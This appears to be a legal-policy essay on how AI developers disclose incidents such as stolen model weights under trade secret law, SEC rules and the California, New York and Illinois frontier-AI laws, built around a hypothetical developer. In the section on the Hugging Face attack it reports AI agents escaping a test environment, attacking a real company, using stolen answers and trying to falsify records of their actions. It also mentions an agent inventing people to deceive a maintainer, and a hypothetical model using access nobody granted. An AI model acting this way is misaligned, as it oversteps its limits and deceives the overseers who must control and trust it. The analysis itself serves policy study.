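Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, another law firm's account, cites the contracts that required Google's employees to keep information in strict confidence. In November 2025, the federal Fourth Circuit appeals court held that confidentiality agreements alone may be enough for a trade secret claim to survive an early motion to dismiss, according to IPWatchdog's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies 'Reasonable Efforts' Standard for DTSA Trade Secret Protection*. The owner would still have to prove its case later.

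These decisions suggest that candour is risky but that lawyers can easily overstate the risk. A developer with sensible protections and one bad flaw has a good chance of keeping its claim. None of the rulings appears to have depended on a public incident report. In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand internal records, so Larkfield's competitor would probably learn about the plain-text tokens anyway. The vague report would mainly keep the fact from other developers, who can't demand those records.

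Courts can also help a victim stay silent. Bird & Bird's *Practical assistance from the courts in relation to ransomware attacks* describes a 2022 case in which the English High Court granted an injunction against unknown hackers who had stolen a company's confidential data in a ransomware attack. The court let the company remain anonymous, so it kept its legal protection without telling competitors, customers or the public that it was the victim.

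### How to describe stolen weights

Model weights may be the most valuable thing a developer can lose, but a report on their theft does not have to reveal much. The Ding case is a useful comparison because the public knows what he took in general terms, as well as when and how he took it. He pasted text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. A company could use those facts to look for the same behaviour among its own staff without learning how to build Google's chips.

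If the intruder had copied part of Finch-3's weights, Larkfield could publish a similar account:

> Between 2 and 6 May, an intruder copied about a third of the weights of an unreleased language model. The intruder logged in with a contractor's stolen password, took access tokens that our job scheduler had stored in plain text, and sent the files to a rented server in batches too small to trigger an alert. We noticed on 9 May and have replaced the tokens.

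This does not name Finch-3, so it does not reveal Larkfield's launch plans. Larkfield can add the name once the model is public. Outsiders may also need to know roughly what the model can do, because a thief who has all the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Knowing what share of the weights was stolen helps readers judge the damage. Someone with a third of a model generally cannot run it, though they may learn something about its design. Larkfield should be careful about giving the amount in gigabytes. If the complete files take up 800 gigabytes and each weight takes up two bytes, the model has about 400 billion weights, a number many developers treat as secret. Saying "about a third" does not reveal that number. Larkfield can leave out the alert threshold for security reasons, since the next intruder could use it.

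Publishing the weights would give anyone the model without showing how the intruder got in. If Larkfield wants hosting sites to look for stolen copies, it can send them a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. A site can compare hashes without seeing the original, but this would catch only exact copies because changing even one weight produces a different hash.

Fireworks AI admitted the theft of "incomplete models" in November but revealed nothing about their weights. New state laws and the EU AI Act may require developers to report stolen weights to an authority.

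### What investors learn

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States have another reason to disclose. In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between regular reports. A company that suffers a cybersecurity incident has to decide whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If it decides that the incident is material, the company generally has four business days to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business.

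Under an instruction to Item 1.05, a company need not disclose specific or technical information about its planned response, its systems or its possible vulnerabilities if the detail would impede its response or repairs. This is a security exception and does not mention trade secrets. Companies have little need for a trade secret exception, because they can describe the nature and scope of a theft without explaining what makes the stolen material valuable. The sample notice about Finch-3 contains more technical detail than the rule would require.

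When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that an accidental exposure can count as a cybersecurity incident. A listed company in Anthropic's position would therefore have had to assess whether the leak of its source code and product plans was material, even if it called the leak a packaging mistake. OpenAI had no such duty in early 2023, when it was privately held and the rule did not yet exist.

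Evidence on what companies tell investors about AI incidents comes mostly from incidents other than stolen or leaked code and model weights. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news coverage. They then searched three types of SEC filing from the twelve months after each incident. The companies identified the incident in only four cases. In three more, they reported a related lawsuit or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident.

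For another 278 incidents, the filings contained general language about a similar technology or harm. Only 84 of those matched both. The researchers found nothing related for the remaining 22. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and found no disclosure that their searches had missed.

The result provides little evidence about stolen code or weights. The 307 incidents include failures of self-driving cars, biased decisions and false information, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of them. The researchers excluded private companies. They do not claim that any incident was material or that any company broke the rules.

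Trade secrecy is unlikely to explain most of the omissions, because the incidents were already public when the researchers collected them. Financial impact is a better explanation, because the incidents that companies did disclose to investors tended to have formal legal consequences or a visible financial effect, such as the reported impacts of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise. A company could likewise leave out a theft of weights if it decided that the theft would not affect its results.

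*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies an easier test to a larger set of incidents. A company passes if its filings ever mentioned the type of risk involved, even if they never mentioned the incident. Even when the researchers sorted the risks into just seven broad groups, the companies had never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 42% of the incidents.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC build on its cybersecurity rule and define which AI incidents are material. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and losing access to another company's model. This would tell investors about more AI failures, but it would add less to what they learn about stolen weights, because Item 1.05 already covers the theft if it is material.

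## Incident reports under the California, New York and Illinois laws

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to a state office. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of its wording and take effect at the start of 2027. Legislators changed the bills substantially before passing them, so commentary on the drafts is often wrong about the final laws.

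All three laws apply to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, face fines for not reporting them.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of event:

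1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

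A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

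Theft of weights is therefore not reportable in itself. If an intruder copied every one of Finch-3's weights and nobody got hurt, Larkfield would not normally have to tell the state. The item on theft mentions only weights, so it would not cover stolen source code or training methods even if someone did get hurt.

If an AI agent stole another developer's weights on its own, the theft might fall under the item on catastrophic risk, because SB 53 counts intangible property and the weights could be worth over $1 billion. But the owner would still have the weights after they were copied, and a fall in the value of the owner's shares doesn't count as property damage, so it is hard to say what the owner would have lost.

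SB 53's section on whistleblowers has a second, broader definition, which also covers theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". The reporting section lacks those words. The mismatch is probably left over from an earlier draft that would have made developers report thefts that caused only property damage or loss. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which reports went to the Attorney General, who could also update the definition of a large developer. The final Act gives the Attorney General neither role.

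### What happens to a report

Suppose that the intruder who broke into Larkfield copied all of Finch-3 in early May and used it on 1 June to attack a hospital's network. A pump failed and injured a patient. On a natural reading, the theft became a critical safety incident only when the patient was injured, so Larkfield has 15 days from discovering the injury to report the incident. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, perhaps because the intruder is still inside the hospital's network, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

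The ordinary report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates California's response to fires and earthquakes. It needs only four facts, and Larkfield could supply them like this:

1. The theft took place from 2 to 6 May and the attack on 1 June.
2. The incident qualifies because someone copied a frontier model's weights and a person suffered bodily injury as a result.
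3. An intruder stole the model and used it to attack a hospital, where a pump failed and injured a patient.
4. The incident did not involve our own internal use of the model.

None of this reveals a trade secret. The report also leaves out the contractor's stolen password and the tokens in plain text, the details other developers would most want to know. Larkfield may amend the report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

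The office must review the report. The office or the Attorney General may then send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Legislators may receive a redacted copy, according to CalMatters (2025). The listed recipients don't include other developers or hospitals.

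Members of the public cannot get the report through a records request. California's Legislature has to explain why when it limits public access to official records, and here it said the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets. But the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, so it would apply long after the hospital had repaired its systems.

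The public may learn something about incidents from an annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must send to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027. The report must give anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. If only one or two developers have reported incidents, the office may find it hard to describe them without identifying the developers, and could report little more than the number of incidents.

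It is not publicly known whether any developer has filed a report. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which has the link for confidential submissions, gives no count of reports.

### The separate rule on redactions

SB 53 also requires developers to publish safety documents, and the rule on redacting trade secrets applies to these. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report.

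In these documents, a developer may redact text when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Larkfield could write, "We have removed a description of one detection method because an intruder could use it." Readers would then know that Larkfield removed the text for security reasons rather than competitive ones.

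No such law requires developers to describe or justify redactions in voluntary accounts of incidents. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to do so when it removed the context about its research model from METR's study. Readers of the study know about the redaction because METR had negotiated for its disclosure.

The published framework still matters for one kind of incident that developers need not report, because it must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft. If Larkfield had promised in its framework to encrypt its access tokens, the theft of Finch-3 could reveal that it had broken that promise. The Attorney General could then seek a fine of up to $1 million, but only after learning about the theft.

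### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so neither requires a developer to report stolen weights if no physical harm results. They also use the same test for redactions in published documents. The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after it has facts to reasonably believe so |
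| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Trade secret risks when officials pass on a report | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them | Officials must strongly consider them |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

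*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives officials the most freedom to share information. They may send reports to any other governmental body and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. They may also share the summaries that large developers regularly submit about catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The California and Illinois clauses on sharing with other parts of government do not mention those summaries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises such limits because assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information that matters to national security.

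None of the three laws expressly gives officials a right to see the unredacted versions of published safety documents, though Hattingh noted in September 2025 that drafts in New York and Illinois did. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state's new office can make its own rules, so officials there may be able to add this right. In a lawsuit, an Attorney General could probably demand the unredacted text, which is presumably why developers have to keep it.

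Illinois gives the fullest access to auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year and provide all the materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. METR's team worked under a similar arrangement at OpenAI.

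The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Officials also receive the redacted copy. The audit covers the section on safety documents, including whether their redactions were necessary, but not the separate section on incident reports. So an auditor would not be required to check whether Larkfield had reported the attack on the hospital.

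### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with the definition of a reportable incident that all three states use and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. This rules out every item in the definition except the one on deception, which has several conditions.

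The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is hard to define for an AI agent, and that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They also argue that, although the attack happened during a test, OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a controlled environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. They find it hardest to show that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The damage was limited and fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

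They wrote in July, before METR published its study. METR found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions and make their answers look legitimate, which considerably strengthens the case that there was deception. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes an autonomous cyberattack and escape from a developer's control. The case for reporting is stronger than it looked in July, but OpenAI could still argue that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm.

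The timing would have made the decision harder. OpenAI's security staff linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, when METR's investigators were still finding gaps in their data. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that officials would need a report to establish.

Most of the other recent incidents would be at least as hard to fit under these laws. The Claude Code leak included no model weights. Mercor sells training data and Fireworks mainly runs models for its customers, so neither is likely to count as a frontier developer. In the AI Security Institute's test, an agent invented several people to deceive a software maintainer, but the definition requires the model to deceive its own developer.

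A report on the Hugging Face attack would also have added little to what the public already knew, because OpenAI's first public notice, on 21 July, contained more than the four facts SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected them and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI could have answered most of these questions without revealing a trade secret.

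Arnold and Llerena want developers to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt. More broadly, they would base the duty to report on whether an incident could change how officials or the public understand the risks. They would let agencies set detailed requirements and investigate. If an urgent report would interfere with the response, a developer could send a short notice first and a full account later. This is a sensible compromise because writing a long report would distract a company that is still trying to shut out an intruder.

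### Hattingh's objection to the redaction rule

Hattingh mainly objects that legislators let developers decide which trade secrets to remove from their safety documents without creating a process for testing those decisions. The final laws still lack one. An Attorney General could sue a large developer over an unnecessary redaction, but would first have to suspect that it was unnecessary without seeing the missing text. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar point about the whole Act, arguing that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. In Illinois, auditors will see the full text, but Hattingh doubts that private auditors would have the expertise or the interest to settle a disputed trade secret claim.

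Even perfect enforcement could leave outsiders unable to understand a risk, because the facts they need can be real trade secrets. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the entire test from its published framework, leaving outsiders no way to judge whether the test worked.

One of the two changes he proposes is a public interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or about how the developer manages it. The developer could still withhold the information for security reasons, and legislators could protect model weights in every case.

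The other is a procedure for contesting redactions. A developer would send its redactions and the reasons for them to the Attorney General, who could challenge them. The developer could defend its claims or suggest another way to give the public the information, and would then publish a corrected version. Hattingh points out that companies already have to defend trade secret claims under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, which also let members of the public ask for a review, and under several states' fracking rules.

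The changes would work best together. Developers would decide for themselves whether the exception applied if there were no procedure. With only the procedure, officials could reject false claims but would have to accept a real secret even if it hid a serious danger. Hattingh considers the exception more important because it would also weaken developers' expectation of secrecy, which could matter if they later challenged a stricter law as unconstitutional.

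The exception would probably protect OpenAI's redaction of the agents' exact budgets, since readers can understand the danger without them. There is a stronger case for disclosing the missing context on how OpenAI trained its research model, because it may explain why hundreds of agents joined the attack. But Hattingh wrote his proposals for safety frameworks, and none of the three states requires a developer to publish an account of an incident. A state would have to create that duty before either proposal could affect a report like METR's.

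### The case for keeping reports confidential

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping detailed incident reports out of public records. Competitors can request those records as easily as journalists can, and early reports may describe unfixed flaws. A company that expects its competitors and its opponents in court to read its report also has a strong incentive to write as little as possible.

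Arnold and Llerena accept part of this argument even though they want developers to report more. They call for clear confidentiality rules so that companies can trust officials with their intellectual property. They also warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

These arguments support confidentiality for a full technical account, but the states require only a few basic facts. Larkfield's four sentences about the hospital contain nothing that a competitor could use. Legislators could allow the basic facts to be released after a delay and keep any technical annex confidential. The current laws give developers strong confidentiality without requiring them to give officials the technical detail that would justify it.

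### When a contract also requires secrecy

A confidentiality agreement with another company will rarely prevent a compulsory report, because these agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires. If Larkfield had to warn the other company first, it would have plenty of time under California's 15-day deadline but much less under a 72-hour one.

The contract matters more when the report is optional. Suppose Larkfield files its report and learns a week later that the password belonged to an employee of Brill Labelling. All three states allow Larkfield to amend its report, but none requires it to. If Larkfield amended the report to name Brill, Brill could argue that the disclosure was voluntary and therefore breached the contract. The same problem would arise if Larkfield wanted to report a theft of weights that had hurt nobody. A court might well refuse to punish a truthful report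 to a public safety office, but Larkfield's lawyers could not be sure of that.

The rule on redactions in published safety documents refers to the developer's own trade secrets. If Larkfield's framework contained a testing firm's secret method, Larkfield could probably remove it under the provision for complying with other laws, since trade secret law forbids Larkfield to reveal it. A fact that is confidential only because of a contract, such as the testing firm's name, doesn't clearly fit either provision. Larkfield can usually avoid this conflict by careful wording, because the laws require it to explain how far outside testers were involved but don't expressly require it to name them.

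A developer's contract overrides SB 53 only if it is with a federal body and strictly conflicts with the law. If Larkfield built a model for a federal agency under strict secrecy terms, those terms could override its duty to report.

### What employees may tell the authorities

California gives certain employees more protection from confidentiality agreements than it gives their employers. Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and may not punish the employee for doing so. These protections apply if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

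Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. At Larkfield, an engineer on the incident response team would qualify, but a designer who overheard the same facts probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

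If Larkfield failed to report the attack on the hospital, the engineer could take the facts to the Attorney General. If she did so in confidence, the federal immunity in section 1833 would also protect her from a trade secret claim. The two protections overlap but have different gaps:

- SB 53 covers a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law, whereas the federal immunity requires a suspected violation.
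- The federal immunity covers contractors and consultants, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees.
- The federal immunity protects people from liability for revealing a secret. SB 53 also protects them against dismissal and other retaliation.

As worded, the federal immunity also applies to violations by people other than an employer. An employee might therefore have been able to tell the FBI what the hacker took in the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI without facing a trade secret claim. SB 53, had it existed then, would have been less useful, because the employee would have had difficulty presenting a theft of design details as a catastrophic risk.

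Illinois has almost the same whistleblower rules as California, but it adds the agency that receives incident reports to the list of protected recipients. California's list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports there, so an employee seeking protection under the new rules would be safer going to the Attorney General. The main provisions of New York's final law, *S. 8828*, contain no whistleblower section. None of these protections clearly covers an employee who gives a trade secret to a reporter.

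### Federal pre-emption and plans for a stricter law

The federal government can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where that happens. Shortly before New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the threat to state laws depends largely on what courts and Congress do.

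If the federal government adopts a reporting rule, all three states can also let developers follow it instead of the state's rule, provided it is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. In California and Illinois, the federal rule need not require developers to send the state a report, so state officials might never receive one. New York requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it.

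In November 2026, California was still planning to expand its own law. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the plans in September after rejecting a tougher law. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent oversight and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsom criticised the federal government in the announcement for failing to create meaningful oversight of AI.

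*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Legislators could require developers to report a theft like the one at Larkfield by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from the definition.

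## When a US state can force a trade secret into the open

California, New York and Illinois do not make developers publish accounts of incidents, but another state might go further and order Larkfield to post its whole report, including line 3, on how it trained Finch-3. Larkfield could then sue under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires state and federal governments to pay when they take private property for public use, known as a taking.

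American courts have treated forced publication of a trade secret as a possible taking since 1984, in disputes over pesticides, cigarettes and drug prices. The AI company xAI now wants the same protection for facts about its training data. If a state published Larkfield's training method, Larkfield could still use it, so it isn't obvious that the state would have taken anything.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

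A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first register it with the federal government and supply test data. By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it had submitted. Congress had changed the law in 1978 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish most data of this kind. The EPA could also rely on one company's data when it assessed a competitor's application, and Monsanto objected to both practices.

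The Court first had to decide whether the data was property. It looked to the law of Missouri, Monsanto's home state, which treats trade secrets as property. It also observed that an owner can transfer a trade secret or place it in a trust, and that the secret passes to the bankruptcy trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The owner's property is the right to keep others out, so publication destroys it even if the data remains useful to the company that produced it.

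The Court named three factors for deciding whether the government had taken that property: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning roughly what the owner could fairly count on. The Court thought the last factor strong enough to settle the matter by itself, and it sorted Monsanto's data by the date the company submitted it.

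The U.S. Supreme Court held that publishing data submitted before 22 October 1972 was not a taking. The original 1947 law forbade officials to reveal product formulas but did not mention health and safety data. A separate criminal statute punished federal employees who disclosed secrets without authority, but the Court did not read it as a promise to companies. Because pesticides had long worried the public, the Court thought Monsanto should have realised that the government might one day favour disclosure. Justice O'Connor disagreed and would have treated publication of the early data as a taking too.

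Between 22 October 1972 and 30 September 1978, companies could mark data they submitted to the EPA as trade secrets, and the law forbade the agency to publish anything it agreed was secret. The Court called this an explicit guarantee. Publishing data that Monsanto had marked would be a taking if the data were trade secrets and Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation.

From 1 October 1978, companies could know in advance from the amended law what the EPA could publish. A company that still chose to submit its data in exchange for a registration could "hardly argue" that publication had upset its expectations. So the EPA might owe Monsanto money for publishing a toxicology study submitted in September 1978, but would owe nothing for an equally valuable one submitted in October.

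The Court said it was too early to find that any taking had occurred, and it lifted the lower court's ban on enforcing the law because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. Hattingh overstates the result in writing that the Court struck down part of the law. A legislature that breaks a promise of secrecy may have to pay compensation, but its law can remain in force.

### Cigarette ingredients and drug prices

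In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal First Circuit appeals court considered a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients they added to each brand. The state could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The court invalidated the provision. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but according to Hattingh, the court found that they had a reasonable expectation of it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

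Judge Selya agreed with the outcome but reasoned differently. He saw no good reason to weigh the owner's expectations when a state destroys a trade secret, since the secret's value lies in the right to exclude others. In his view, forced publication is a taking in itself, much like seizing land.

*Reilly* is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's treatment of the pre-1972 pesticide data. Both industries had worried the public for decades and neither had an express promise of confidentiality, yet the tobacco companies won and Monsanto lost. One difference is that Monsanto received a registration in return for its data, while the tobacco companies were already selling cigarettes in Massachusetts and gained nothing new. The Massachusetts law also made disclosure easy to justify, since publishing almost any fact about a cigarette "could" reduce some risk.

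A more recent ruling gives legislators more room to require disclosure. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug makers to explain large price increases and report related costs and profits. The state publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets, unless the public interest requires their disclosure. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, argued that every use of this exception would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that argument in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

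The judges compared the Oregon law to the pesticide law as it stood after 1978, because drug makers knew about the exception when they submitted their reports. They added that governments had regulated medicines for more than a century, and that Oregon's own trade secret statute had contained a public interest exception since 1987. They also doubted that publication would always destroy a secret's value, since the state might publish only part of the secret.

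Because PhRMA sued before Oregon had published anything, it had to show that no use of the exception could be lawful. A drug maker whose secret the state published could still bring a claim. PhRMA (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says in its petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling means manufacturers can never assert a takings claim. The Court has not decided whether to hear the case. Moreno (2026) reports in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that on 22 June the Court asked the federal government for its views.

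### xAI and the summaries of training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. A developer might therefore have to disclose that it has licensed data even if the licence forbids it to mention the deal.

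xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made two takings claims, which the Institute for Law & AI describes. One resembles Judge Selya's view, that California is simply appropriating xAI's property. The other is that the law interferes too heavily with xAI's property, which is the kind of claim the Supreme Court weighed for Monsanto.

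On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI had not shown that the summaries the law requires would reveal any particular secret. He objected to its "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

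The ruling leaves room for some facts about datasets to be trade secrets. Bernal wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" (quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but xAI needed to show that it would probably win. It could improve its case by identifying a specific dataset, under seal if necessary, and explaining what a competitor could do with a one-line description of it. That may be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, as the lawyer Loring (2026) notes, so at least two of xAI's competitors found a way to comply. xAI may still have something to lose, since its data may be more unusual than theirs.

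xAI also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech by compelling it to speak. Bernal thought this claim would probably fail too, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports. He followed the Oregon ruling and treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than other speech.

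xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On 22 July Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit group, filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summary to an ingredient label. The comparison does not settle the takings claim, since the tobacco companies won their case over ingredient lists, but those lists were far more detailed than a summary of datasets. The advocacy group CAIDP, in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026.

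If xAI identifies a real secret, the courts will have to decide what it could reasonably have expected. AB 2013 also covers models that developers released before the legislature passed it, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim. California replies that xAI should have expected more regulation even though generative AI is new.

xAI responds in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supports the drug makers at the Supreme Court, that heavy regulation can't defeat an expectation of secrecy, because Monsanto had a valid one in a heavily regulated industry. This reading is selective, because Monsanto's valid expectation came from the explicit guarantee of 1972. For the earlier data, which had no guarantee, the Court counted the long history of regulation against Monsanto. California's argument also has a weakness. The government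 had regulated pesticides for nearly 75 years by 1984, while the public had been using chatbots for less than two years when California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024.

### A law that required public incident reports

If a state required every developer that sells there to publish a full account of any serious break-in within 60 days, with no exemption for trade secrets, Larkfield would have little chance of withholding most of its report on constitutional grounds. The dates, the contractor's stolen password and the tokens in plain text are not trade secrets, because a competitor could not profit from them. The state would therefore not be taking Larkfield's property, whatever Larkfield had expected. Larkfield might still have good security reasons to delay line 1, but they would not support a takings claim.

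Line 3 is different, because Larkfield's training method probably is a trade secret. The result could depend on dates. If Larkfield developed the method in 2027, the state passed its law in 2028 and the intruder broke in during 2029, both sides would have an argument:

- The state would say that Larkfield kept selling its models after 2028 and so accepted the new terms, as Monsanto did after 1978.
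- Larkfield would say that it had invested in the method before the law existed. It would add that Monsanto could keep new data secret by not applying for a registration, whereas nobody chooses to have a break-in.

Larkfield's second point seems strong. It could have left the state in 2028, but that is a lot to give up to keep one method secret, and leaving after the break-in would probably be too late. Its claim would be much weaker for a method developed in 2029, when it already knew the rules. Legislators could therefore reduce the risk by applying the law only to models trained after it passed.

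They could also ask for less detail. Larkfield could explain the incident by saying that it had trained Finch-3 to persist with network repairs, and that this training sometimes rewarded the model for using access nobody had granted. It would not need to mention the 40,000 simulated repairs or the two failed methods. The Ninth Circuit's remark about partial publication supports this approach, because the most valuable part of the information would stay secret. OpenAI gave about this much detail when it wrote that it had trained its research model for persistence and collaboration, so a law requiring the same would be fairly easy to defend.

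Brill Labelling would have a more sympathetic claim if the report had to describe its grading methods. Brill did not suffer the break-in, and the state gives it nothing in return for its secret. However, its contract with Larkfield probably allows disclosures that the law requires. After 2028 Brill would know that a client's incident report might expose its methods, and it could share less with clients or charge them more. It would have a better argument if its contract dated from before 2028. The state could avoid the dispute by requiring Larkfield to say that the password came from a data supplier, without describing how the supplier grades answers. Brill's name would probably not be a trade secret if its work for Larkfield had no competitive value.

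### Whether today's exemptions will bind later legislatures

Hattingh worries that the current exemptions will make a stricter law harder to pass. If a state lets developers redact any trade secret, even one that concerns a serious danger, they may come to rely on that treatment and later claim a reasonable expectation of it. His best support is *Reilly*, where the court found such an expectation in legal tradition alone.

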